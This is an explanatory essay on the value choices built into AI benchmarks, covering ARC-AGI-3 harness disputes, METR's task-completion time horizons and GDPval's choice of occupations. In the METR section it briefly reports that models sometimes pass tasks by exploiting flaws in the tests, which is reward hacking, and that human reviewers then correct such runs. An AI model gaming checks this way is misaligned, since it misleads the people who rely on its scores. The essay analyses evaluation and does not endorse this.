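# Hidden value choices in AI capability benchmarks and metrics

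## What is an AI benchmark, and what would make one value-neutral?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. The word comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a surface that held a level support for the surveyor's rod. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a European Commission Joint Research Centre review of about 100 critical studies, recounts that history. It also reports that developers feature benchmark scores prominently when they market a new model, and that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

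Many headline scores concern task completion, productivity or efficiency. Task completion is the share of set tasks that a system finishes to a stated standard. Productivity is the amount of valuable work produced from a given input, usually an hour of someone's time. Efficiency is the result a system achieves for a given amount of money, time, computing or whatever else somebody decides to count. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, when it promised "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

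Someone has to set the standard, decide which work is valuable and choose the costs before any of these definitions can yield a number. Some of those decisions are value choices, meaning decisions in designing or reading a metric that depend on what a person thinks is important, fair or harmful, and not on facts alone.

### Seven decisions behind one score

Suppose a city housing office gets repair requests from tenants by letter, and an analyst wants to know whether an AI system can tell the urgent letters from the routine ones. The analyst collects 100 letters, records the right label for each in an answer key, and has the system label them too. The letters, key and scoring rule make up the benchmark. The scoring rule, called the metric, turns the system's labels into a number, in the simplest case the percentage that match the key. The construct is the quality the analyst wants to measure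 but cannot observe directly, here perhaps judgement about urgency. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that quality, and psychologists have long had methods for gathering such evidence. The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same letters.

The analyst first has to name the ability being tested. It could be called "sorting letters", "judging urgency" or "understanding tenants". Facts can rule out some names. If a crude program that searches for the words "gas" and "flood" scores as well as the best system, "understanding tenants" is the wrong name. But facts alone can't settle which ability is most worth testing, because that depends on who wants to know and why. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) separates evaluations by their users, such as engineers hunting for errors, buyers choosing a model, and regulators deciding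 whether a system is ready for use.

Designers of real benchmarks face the same decision. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of 135 small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player can try to minimize time, computing or exposure to risk. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers combine all of these into one quantity, the number of moves a player needs, and call this an "opinionated decision".

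The next step is to choose the tasks. If the letters should resemble the office's ordinary post, last year's records determine the mix, such as 80 routine letters and 20 urgent ones, with 10 of the 100 in languages other than English. Whether they should resemble the ordinary post is a separate question, and an analyst who worries mainly about rare disasters would include far more letters about gas leaks. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize dropped or revised any game that proved too difficult for its human testers. Its statement that humans can solve every game therefore reflects this selection rule as much as human ability.

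Writing the correct answers is partly a factual task, since an engineer can check whether a boiler was leaking, but it can also require value judgments. Suppose a letter reports a broken heater in October, in a flat with a newborn. Two conscientious clerks could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the letter is urgent, because "urgent" means roughly "deserves to go ahead of other people's repairs". Puzzle games mostly avoid this problem because the program defines what counts as winning a level.

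Now let two systems take the test, with these results.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that match the key, of 100 | 92 | 85 |
| Urgent letters marked routine | 8 | 0 |
| Routine letters marked urgent | 0 | 15 |
| Matches among the 90 English letters | 88 | 76 |
| Matches among the 10 other letters | 4 | 9 |

Under a scoring rule that treats all errors alike, A wins by 92 to 85. If one missed emergency instead counts as much as *w* false alarms, A's errors total 8*w* and B's total 15, so B wins when *w* is greater than 15/8, or just under two. The weight depends partly on facts, such as the price of a wasted visit and how often a missed leak injures someone, but someone must still decide how many wasted visits are worth one injury. The exact figure hardly matters, though, since an analyst who sets *w* at five and one who sets it at fifty will both choose B. An analyst who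 counts errors equally will choose A, perhaps without noticing that equal counting is also a weight.

Published results show reversals of the same kind. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI developer Anthropic reports two kinds of score for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. Its model Fable 5.2 beats its Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when marked against a rubric, but loses by 1785 to 1800 on an Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, as in chess. The scoring rule in ARC-AGI-3 squares a player's efficiency, so someone who needs twice the human number of moves on a level earns 25% rather than 50%. The designers' reason is that a simple ratio would give wasteful play too much credit, which is sensible but is also a judgment about how much credit such play deserves.

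Whether a system outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose the office's veteran clerks score 94 on the letters and its new recruits score 88. System A is then worse than the veterans but better than the recruits. ARC Prize describes every game as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people beat each one. In its own records for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Both figures are correct, but they are very different human baselines. For the earlier ARC-AGI-2, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* puts the average tested person's score at 53% or lower, which two AI systems had already exceeded.

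Yet changing the baseline can also be harmless. On each level, ARC Prize at first compared a system's moves with those of the second-best human player, and later switched to the median player. At the same time, it raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%. Together, the two changes increased scores by half a percentage point.

Combining results into one score requires someone to choose how much each result counts. If every letter counts equally, A leads by 92 to 85. If the analyst averages the English letters and the other letters separately and then gives the two groups equal weight, A falls to about 69% and B rises to about 87%. The right weighting depends on whether the office cares about the typical letter or about serving each group of tenants tolerably well. ARC-AGI-3 also weights its results. In a five-level game, the last level counts five times as much as the first,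 on the grounds that the first is close to a tutorial.

Last, the analyst reports a headline. It could state a plain fact, such as "System A matched the office's labels on 92 of 100 letters." If the analyst instead writes "System A handles repairs better than new staff," that claim depends on every earlier decision, but readers can't see those decisions in the headline.

OpenAI's release page of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a sentence of this second type: "Astra also saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote adds that OpenAI ran the model in its own harness, the software that controls a model's tools and memory, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model must decide which notes to keep, and 99.9% in a harness that preserves the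 model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's launch slogan made a broader claim, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It called the result a major milestone but said that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

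The 99.9% score is accurate, but it was measured with the model in one particular setup, and the release page presents it as a property of the model itself. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues more generally that benchmark results are inferences, and that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task.

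### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who disagree about whether a benchmark is neutral often mean different things by "neutral", so both can be right. The word may mean that the benchmark applies the same rules to every system, that its maker's interests didn't influence it, or that its result doesn't depend on any view of what matters.

Whether two scores were produced under the same rules is a factual matter, and in the best-known comparison from the Astra launch they were not. Many outlets set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness and Astra's from OpenAI's own. The difference mattered, because even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, well above its best result in the standard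 one. Similarly, Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 lists different laboratories' scores on the security test CyScenarioBench in one row, although a footnote discloses that each laboratory's scores come from different tasks.

Treating every model equally doesn't settle which rules to use. ARC Prize defends its standard harness as an "apples-to-apples comparison" and adds that a future AGI ought to be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI defends its own harness on the grounds that customers use the model with the harness's features switched on. An evaluator could apply either policy evenly by running every model in the minimal harness or every model with its own maker's tools. A scientist interested in the bare model and a firm about to buy a product would have good reasons to choose differently. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

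A developer's interests can affect what it reports even when every number is accurate, because it chooses which results to publish. Those interests are a reason to check a score, but they don't make it wrong. OpenAI's release page for Astra includes tests that the company built itself, such as "Internal Design Tasks". EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI reported no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of professional work, although its definition of AGI refers to economic work. The omission doesn't prove a self-interested motive, and the release page also includes results that OpenAI presumably would have liked to be better. For example, on the general test Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

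Freedom from any view of what matters is a much stronger property. Automated benchmarks lack it because, as Eriksson and colleagues describe them, people decide on the tasks, the data and the metrics before the test runs without them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) puts it more bluntly: "Benchmarks are made, not found". *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to claiming that benchmarks do have this property, saying that predefined metrics bring a rigour that "eliminates the ambiguity of human judgment", unlike the Turing test, where a person decides whether the machine seems human. This is partly right, since two strangers who run the housing test on system A will both get 92, and that agreement is worth having.

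A benchmark can test every model in the same way and still depend on a view about how to live. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) presents FAI-C-ST, which gives every model the same test and rates its moral reasoning and practical guidance by a Christian framework. Its designers reused the procedure and the method of combining scores from a sister benchmark, and changed only the rubrics and the judge's instructions about which outlook to adopt.

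The housing test also depends on value choices, even if a disinterested analyst runs it fairly, because someone had to decide what "urgent" means and how serious a missed emergency is. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that "no benchmark is neutral". That seems right if "neutral" means free of any view about what matters, but too strong if it means applying the same rules to every system, which evaluators can and often do achieve. The results can still be factual. Once the office has fixed its answer key and announced that a missed emergency counts as five false alarms, it is a fact that B did better than A on these letters. Philosophers disagree about whether a fact that depends on such choices is as objective as a measurement can be.

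### Value choices and technical faults

Some faults in a benchmark are technical, meaning that the test fails by the standard of its own aim. If a clerk types "routine" beside a gas leak that the office's own rules class as urgent, the answer key is wrong. If the 100 letters and their labels were on the web when a developer trained its system, the system may be recalling answers when the analyst believes it is judging letters. A manager who wants to save money and a tenants' union that wants faster repairs would both want these faults fixed, but they would still disagree about the newborn's heater afterward. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, draws a similar distinction between leakage of test questions into training data and the assumptions about an ability that designers build into a benchmark, which would remain even in a test with no leakage.

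OpenAI addressed a possible fault of this sort in its security results for Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Those vulnerabilities might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a second set from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% on the old set to 5.5% on the new one. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so the drop does not measure leakage. But the perfect score was a poor guide to performance on new cases, although Astra ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol on both sets.

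Faults in a benchmark are not always easy to distinguish from value choices. In at least one level of ARC-AGI-3, a player who made an unlucky early move could no longer reach the lowest possible number of moves, however well they played afterwards. ARC Prize treated this as a defect because it wanted to measure reasoning, not luck. This was its main reason for moving the baseline from the second-best player to the median. The diagnosis is sound given that aim, but a designer who thought that guarding against bad luck is part of acting intelligently could have left the scoring as it was.

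## What does a task-completion score treat as success?

Most paid work, unlike a puzzle game, has no built-in rule for winning, so anyone who scores an AI system on work must decide what counts as finishing a task and how often the system must finish it to count as able to do it. The best-known score of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In 2026, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, meaning it expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks like those in its collection that would take a skilled person 12 hours.

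According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR's chart of these horizons against release dates convinced many people that AI is advancing exponentially and helped set off calls for a slowdown, including from US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From 228 tasks to one number

METR's suite has contained 228 tasks since January 2026. They range from about a second of human work to somewhat under 30 hours, and most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has clear success criteria that a program can check. METR excludes work that people could easily split up. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

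METR next estimates how long each task takes people by paying professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically gets about four human attempts, and that for 29% of tasks METR had no usable measurements and relied on an expert's estimate.

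The AI model then attempts each task several times, and the scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, regardless of how long it took. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. METR says AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time for a task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula. If *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *p* is its predicted chance of success, the formula can be written as

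p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

where ^ marks a power. The left side is the odds of success, and β is a slope that determines how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and β that best fit the model's record of passes and fails, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. When *t* equals *h*, the odds are even and *p* is 50%. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

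t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% horizon, the term in brackets is 1/4.

### How often is often enough?

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, then lowered it to 11 hours 59 minutes in March 2026 after correcting a mistake in its curve fitting. The model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same attempts at the same tasks, yet one is about ten times the other. A headline could accurately report either, but the two would give readers very different ideas of what the model can do.

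The right reliability threshold, meaning the success rate at which someone is willing to say that a system can do a task, depends on what happens when it fails. Suppose that handing a task to the model gains *B* if it succeeds and loses *L* if it fails, compared with not handing it over. The expected gain is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

p > L / (B + L)

or, in terms of odds, when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *L*/*B*. A 50% threshold is therefore right when a failure costs exactly as much as a success gains. Putting the rule into METR's formula shows how the longest task worth delegating to Opus 4.6 shrinks as failures become more costly.

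| Loss from a failure | Success rate needed | Longest task worth delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the gain from a success | 50% | 12 hours |
| 4 times the gain | 80% | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 9 times the gain | 90% | about 18 minutes |
| 49 times the gain | 98% | about 1 minute |

The last two rows extend the fitted curve to success rates that METR doesn't report, so they are illustrations and not measurements. On this curve, each time the loss doubles relative to the gain, the longest task worth delegating falls to less than a third of its previous length. People who disagree slightly about how bad a failure is can therefore disagree widely about what the model is ready to do. Philosophers discuss this kind of weighing, where one error is worse than the other, as inductive risk.

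Thomas Kwa (2026) writes in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and people can't easily check the result. For example, an AI that moves a company's customer records to a new database might damage a few hundred of them without anyone noticing for months. Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original time horizon paper, adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes more human work to fix. In the formula, *L* grows as the tasks get longer.

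For other work, 50% is far too strict. A programmer might need two hours to write a script but only ten minutes to test one written by an AI. The programmer saves 110 minutes if the AI succeeds and loses ten if it fails, so using the AI saves time on average if its success rate is above 10/120, or about 8%. Whether a 50% horizon overstates or understates a model's usefulness therefore depends largely on how quickly someone can catch its mistakes, and METR's calculation doesn't include that time.

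An average success rate also hides differences between tasks of the same length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. They calculate that if attempts were independent, an AI's repeated attempts at a task would all pass or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual figure is 83%. Trying again therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests. But a manager who learns to recognize the tasks that GPT-5 always completes could safely delegate those even if failures are expensive.

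METR reports 50% horizons mainly for statistical reasons. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors in the test, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR also points out that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher success rates.

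The statistical argument is good, but the similarity between the two trends is weaker evidence than it looks. Kwa acknowledges that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate, because METR fits a single curve with two adjustable numbers to all of a model's results. In one check, METR altered the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this was better than the model's real performance, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. This happened because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the best-fitting curve steeper.

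Another objection is that any fixed threshold makes AI progress look too slow. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so requiring a 50% success rate at every length may hold a model to a higher standard than a person. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore recommends comparing AI success rates with human ones. The post concedes that the resulting horizons are very sensitive to the human baseline, but says that a stronger baseline moves the estimated date of human-level performance only from early to late 2026. This comparison suits an employer choosing between a model and a contractor. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to let a model run unsupervised, who needs to know how often the model fails, regardless of how often people do.

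### Whose hours?

METR measures every horizon in human hours, so the result depends on which people it timed. They are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They usually start a task with no background knowledge of the project. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Kwa adds that the best engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would be faster. Timing faster people would shorten the recorded time for every task and lower every model's horizon, even if the models performed the same.

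METR also has to decide how to combine the times. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third person gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, so METR would call this a two-hour task. The ordinary arithmetic mean is two and a half hours, or 25% more, which is about the average difference Kwa reports for METR's data. The arithmetic mean would suit an employer who wants to predict a wage bill, because the employer pays for total hours. The geometric mean is less sensitive to one very slow worker and fits well with a curve based on ratios of times. The right measure of the task's length therefore depends on what someone wants to know.

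The third person's six hours don't count. Kwa says that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that treating them as evidence of longer tasks would increase the measured lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. METR's choice therefore makes AI look less capable than the alternative would, although critics sometimes suspect its methods of exaggerating progress.

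Some uncertainty about human times is measurement error, which everyone would like to reduce whatever their purposes. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest will tend to be ones whose length METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR says it is very unsure of the size of the effect.

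### Who decides that the work is done?

METR's scoring is mostly automatic. For example, a program might check whether code gives the right outputs or whether a trained classifier is accurate enough. This helps because METR makes around 1,000 runs to evaluate a model and can apply the same test to every one. People still have to make some decisions, because models sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review those runs and settle any changes to the scores. The reviewers have to distinguish a clever solution from a cheat, which depends on what they think the task was for.

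The alternative is holistic scoring, in which someone judges whether the work is good enough to use. A programmer might check whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project and handles cases the tests missed. METR reports that AI performance "drops substantially" under holistic scoring. The blog post *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* cites a METR follow-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software projects. METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests.

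Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. In the same autumn, the best public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and finds that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's.

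The gap is too large to dismiss, but those multiples don't isolate the effect of the scoring method. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from scores on Epoch's index instead of using METR's measurements. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's, and some may have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. Still, the evidence indicates that success on tidy tasks with automatic checks is a poor guide to how long a task a model can complete inside a company.

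Holistic scores also involve value choices. A maintainer might reject working code because it lacks documentation, which matters in a program that others will maintain for ten years but hardly at all in a script that someone will run once. Reviewers also reject code written by people, so an evaluator can't say that an AI falls short of human professionals without knowing how often the same reviewers would reject a professional's code if they didn't know who wrote it.

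Automatic tests may also keep overestimating how well models perform in the real world. Kwa notes that developers can turn any automatically scored task into a training exercise, and that they train models extensively in this way. To avoid overestimating performance, an evaluator would have to build an automatically scored task that is more realistic than the ones the laboratories have, which Kwa considers hard.

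### Which tasks?

Software suits METR, which prioritizes measuring whether AI systems could become dangerous by acting on their own, but someone with other concerns would get a very different horizon. In follow-up work, METR found that horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, while horizons on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the physical world.

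A time horizon makes little sense for some collections of tasks. METR's method assumes that models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa reports that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to how many hours a job takes. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, there is no particular length at which it crosses 50%.

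Even within software, the choice of tasks affects the trend. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Estimated horizons for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

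METR removed or changed tasks mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or models could easily cheat on them. Fixing these technical faults was an improvement. But METR also says that, because it had no rigid rule for selecting the new tasks, their mix of difficulty is probably slightly different, so the revised suite measures a slightly different quantity. The doubling time over the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models.

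By May 2026 even the revised suite was too easy for the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added harder tasks. It estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons for public models of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers.

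The update also included work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably that bar is lower than being useful to METR's own researchers. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

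People often cite the time horizon in debates about whether AI will soon automate AI research, a question METR examined separately in a study of Anthropic. AI research includes deciding what to study as well as writing code, and a time horizon that covers only checkable tasks leaves out the part on which the models are weaker.

### Which claims survive?

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, published in Transformer in January 2026, criticizes how people use the chart. Witkin writes that engineers, researchers and businesspeople share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Kwa published a general reply to METR's critics the same month, without naming Witkin. The two agree on a good deal. Kwa says that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, but defends the main result, the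 rate of improvement on software and research tasks.

Horizon estimates for individual models are imprecise. METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa admits to having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. According to Kwa, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

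The growth rate is more reliable. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the time it takes for horizons to double doesn't change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of November 2026 found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

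An error that grows with task length is more serious. Kwa answers that the tasks span roughly a factor of 10,000 in length, so even this error would have little effect on the long-run trend. The arithmetic supports this. A factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings. If METR has overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, there were 12.3 doublings, and the true doubling time is only 8% longer.

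The same error can have a large effect over a short period. In METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, which is 2.4 doublings. If only the later figure were wrong, and it were twice as high as it should be, the true rise would be 1.4 doublings and the doubling time for that period would be about 70% longer. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that errors in the long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, a related bias that could change the doubling time, and has asked METR for the data to test this. The claim of rapid growth since 2019 is therefore much safer than the claim that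 growth has recently accelerated.

METR's defenders also argue that other benchmarks show the same exponential pattern. Witkin replied that these aren't independent confirmations, because many rely on guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and the leading laboratories train their models aggressively for all of them. Witkin's point about training is the strongest, and Kwa's argument about the range of task lengths doesn't answer it, since such training could raise scores on every benchmark without an equal improvement in ordinary work. OpenAI's internal figures are a partial check, because they come from tasks that its staff wanted done. The success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. So improvement isn't confined to benchmarks, although Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October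 than projections from METR's chart implied.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal improvements. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a spline, a curve that can bend to follow the data, and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. METR's assumption was close to correct for most task lengths, but the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

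Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than the standard method did, mostly because they were more accurate for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same curves. Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth, but their finding weakens claims about how impressive particular jumps were during the GPT-4 era. They also warn that a similar flat or steep stretch could appear among tasks longer than those METR has tested so far.

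The chart is least reliable when used for forecasting. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. They fit the past equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. Even someone who assumes steady exponential growth has to decide which years to fit. If the horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach one working month (167 hours) around September 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would get there around the middle of 2028.

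The meaning of a very long horizon is also unclear. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR's suite had no tasks requiring back-and-forth with a person, so Kwa concludes that "there is no right answer."

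## What does a productivity metric treat as valuable work?

METR's time horizon treats all two-hour tasks as equal, whether the result is a hospital's billing system or a hobbyist's game. A productivity metric also needs a measure of how much the work is worth, and evaluators usually use money. OpenAI's definition of AGI depends on how work is valued. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) quotes that definition as "outperforming humans at most economically valuable work", where "most" could refer to tasks, hours, workers or dollars.

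OpenAI's own test of such work is GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces in a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). A model might have to write a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compare its work with a human expert's.

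### Which occupations count

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the five mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for each occupation as digital or not, and set the cut-off for a mainly digital occupation at 60%. Retail ended up with only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45.

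Suppose a sector employs 100,000 analysts at $150,000 a year and 300,000 clerks at $40,000. The analysts earn $15 billion and the clerks $12 billion, so ranking by total wages puts the analysts first. Ranking by headcount would reverse the order. Raising the clerks' pay above $50,000 would also reverse it, even if their work stayed the same. If another million people look after elderly parents at home without pay, they add nothing to total wages or to a headcount of employees.

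The choice of sectors also affects which occupations are included. Education isn't one of GDPval's nine sectors, and the benchmark has no teachers, but the full list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes concierges, recreation workers and private detectives. OpenAI calls the 60% cut-off a starting point, and a different cut-off could have produced a different list.

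OpenAI used wages to select the occupations in GDPval, but not to weight them in the score. Each occupation has 30 tasks, five of which are in the public set of 220 that OpenAI used for its first published results. The headline score is a share of comparisons, so a concierge's task counts as much as a software developer's.

Patwardhan and colleagues give each task a dollar value by multiplying the hours it takes an expert by the median hourly wage in that occupation. This measures what the work costs, which may be very different from what it is worth to the person who receives it. If a new template lets a nurse write a care plan in one hour instead of two, the plan's dollar value halves, though the patient gets the same plan.

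Weighting tasks by these dollar values would probably have lowered the models' scores, because a minority of expensive tasks make up much of the total value and models did worse on tasks that take longer. In the public set, the average task is worth $398 and the median task $175. In the full set, one task is valued at $32,029, about 6% of the total for all 1,320 tasks.

### What GDPval leaves out

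People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but GDPval tests only part of their work. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude physical work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, which is know-how that's hard to write down. They also exclude tasks that require communication between people or access to personal information or proprietary software. Nursing is included partly because of registered nurses' total wages, which cover bedside care, but the benchmark tests only nursing tasks that produce a digital file.

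GDPval's coverage of the remaining work depends on how finely that work is divided. Its public tasks involve 26 of the 41 broad work activities in the Department of Labor's database (63%), but 208 of 1,470 narrower tasks (14%).

GDPval also leaves out much of the work of finding out what a client wants. Each model gets one attempt and can't ask questions, and experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. In one experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the attached files. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter instructions because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who writes detailed briefs would therefore get more from the model than one who sends a single line.

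### What a win rate hides

The graders worked in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They saw the request and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

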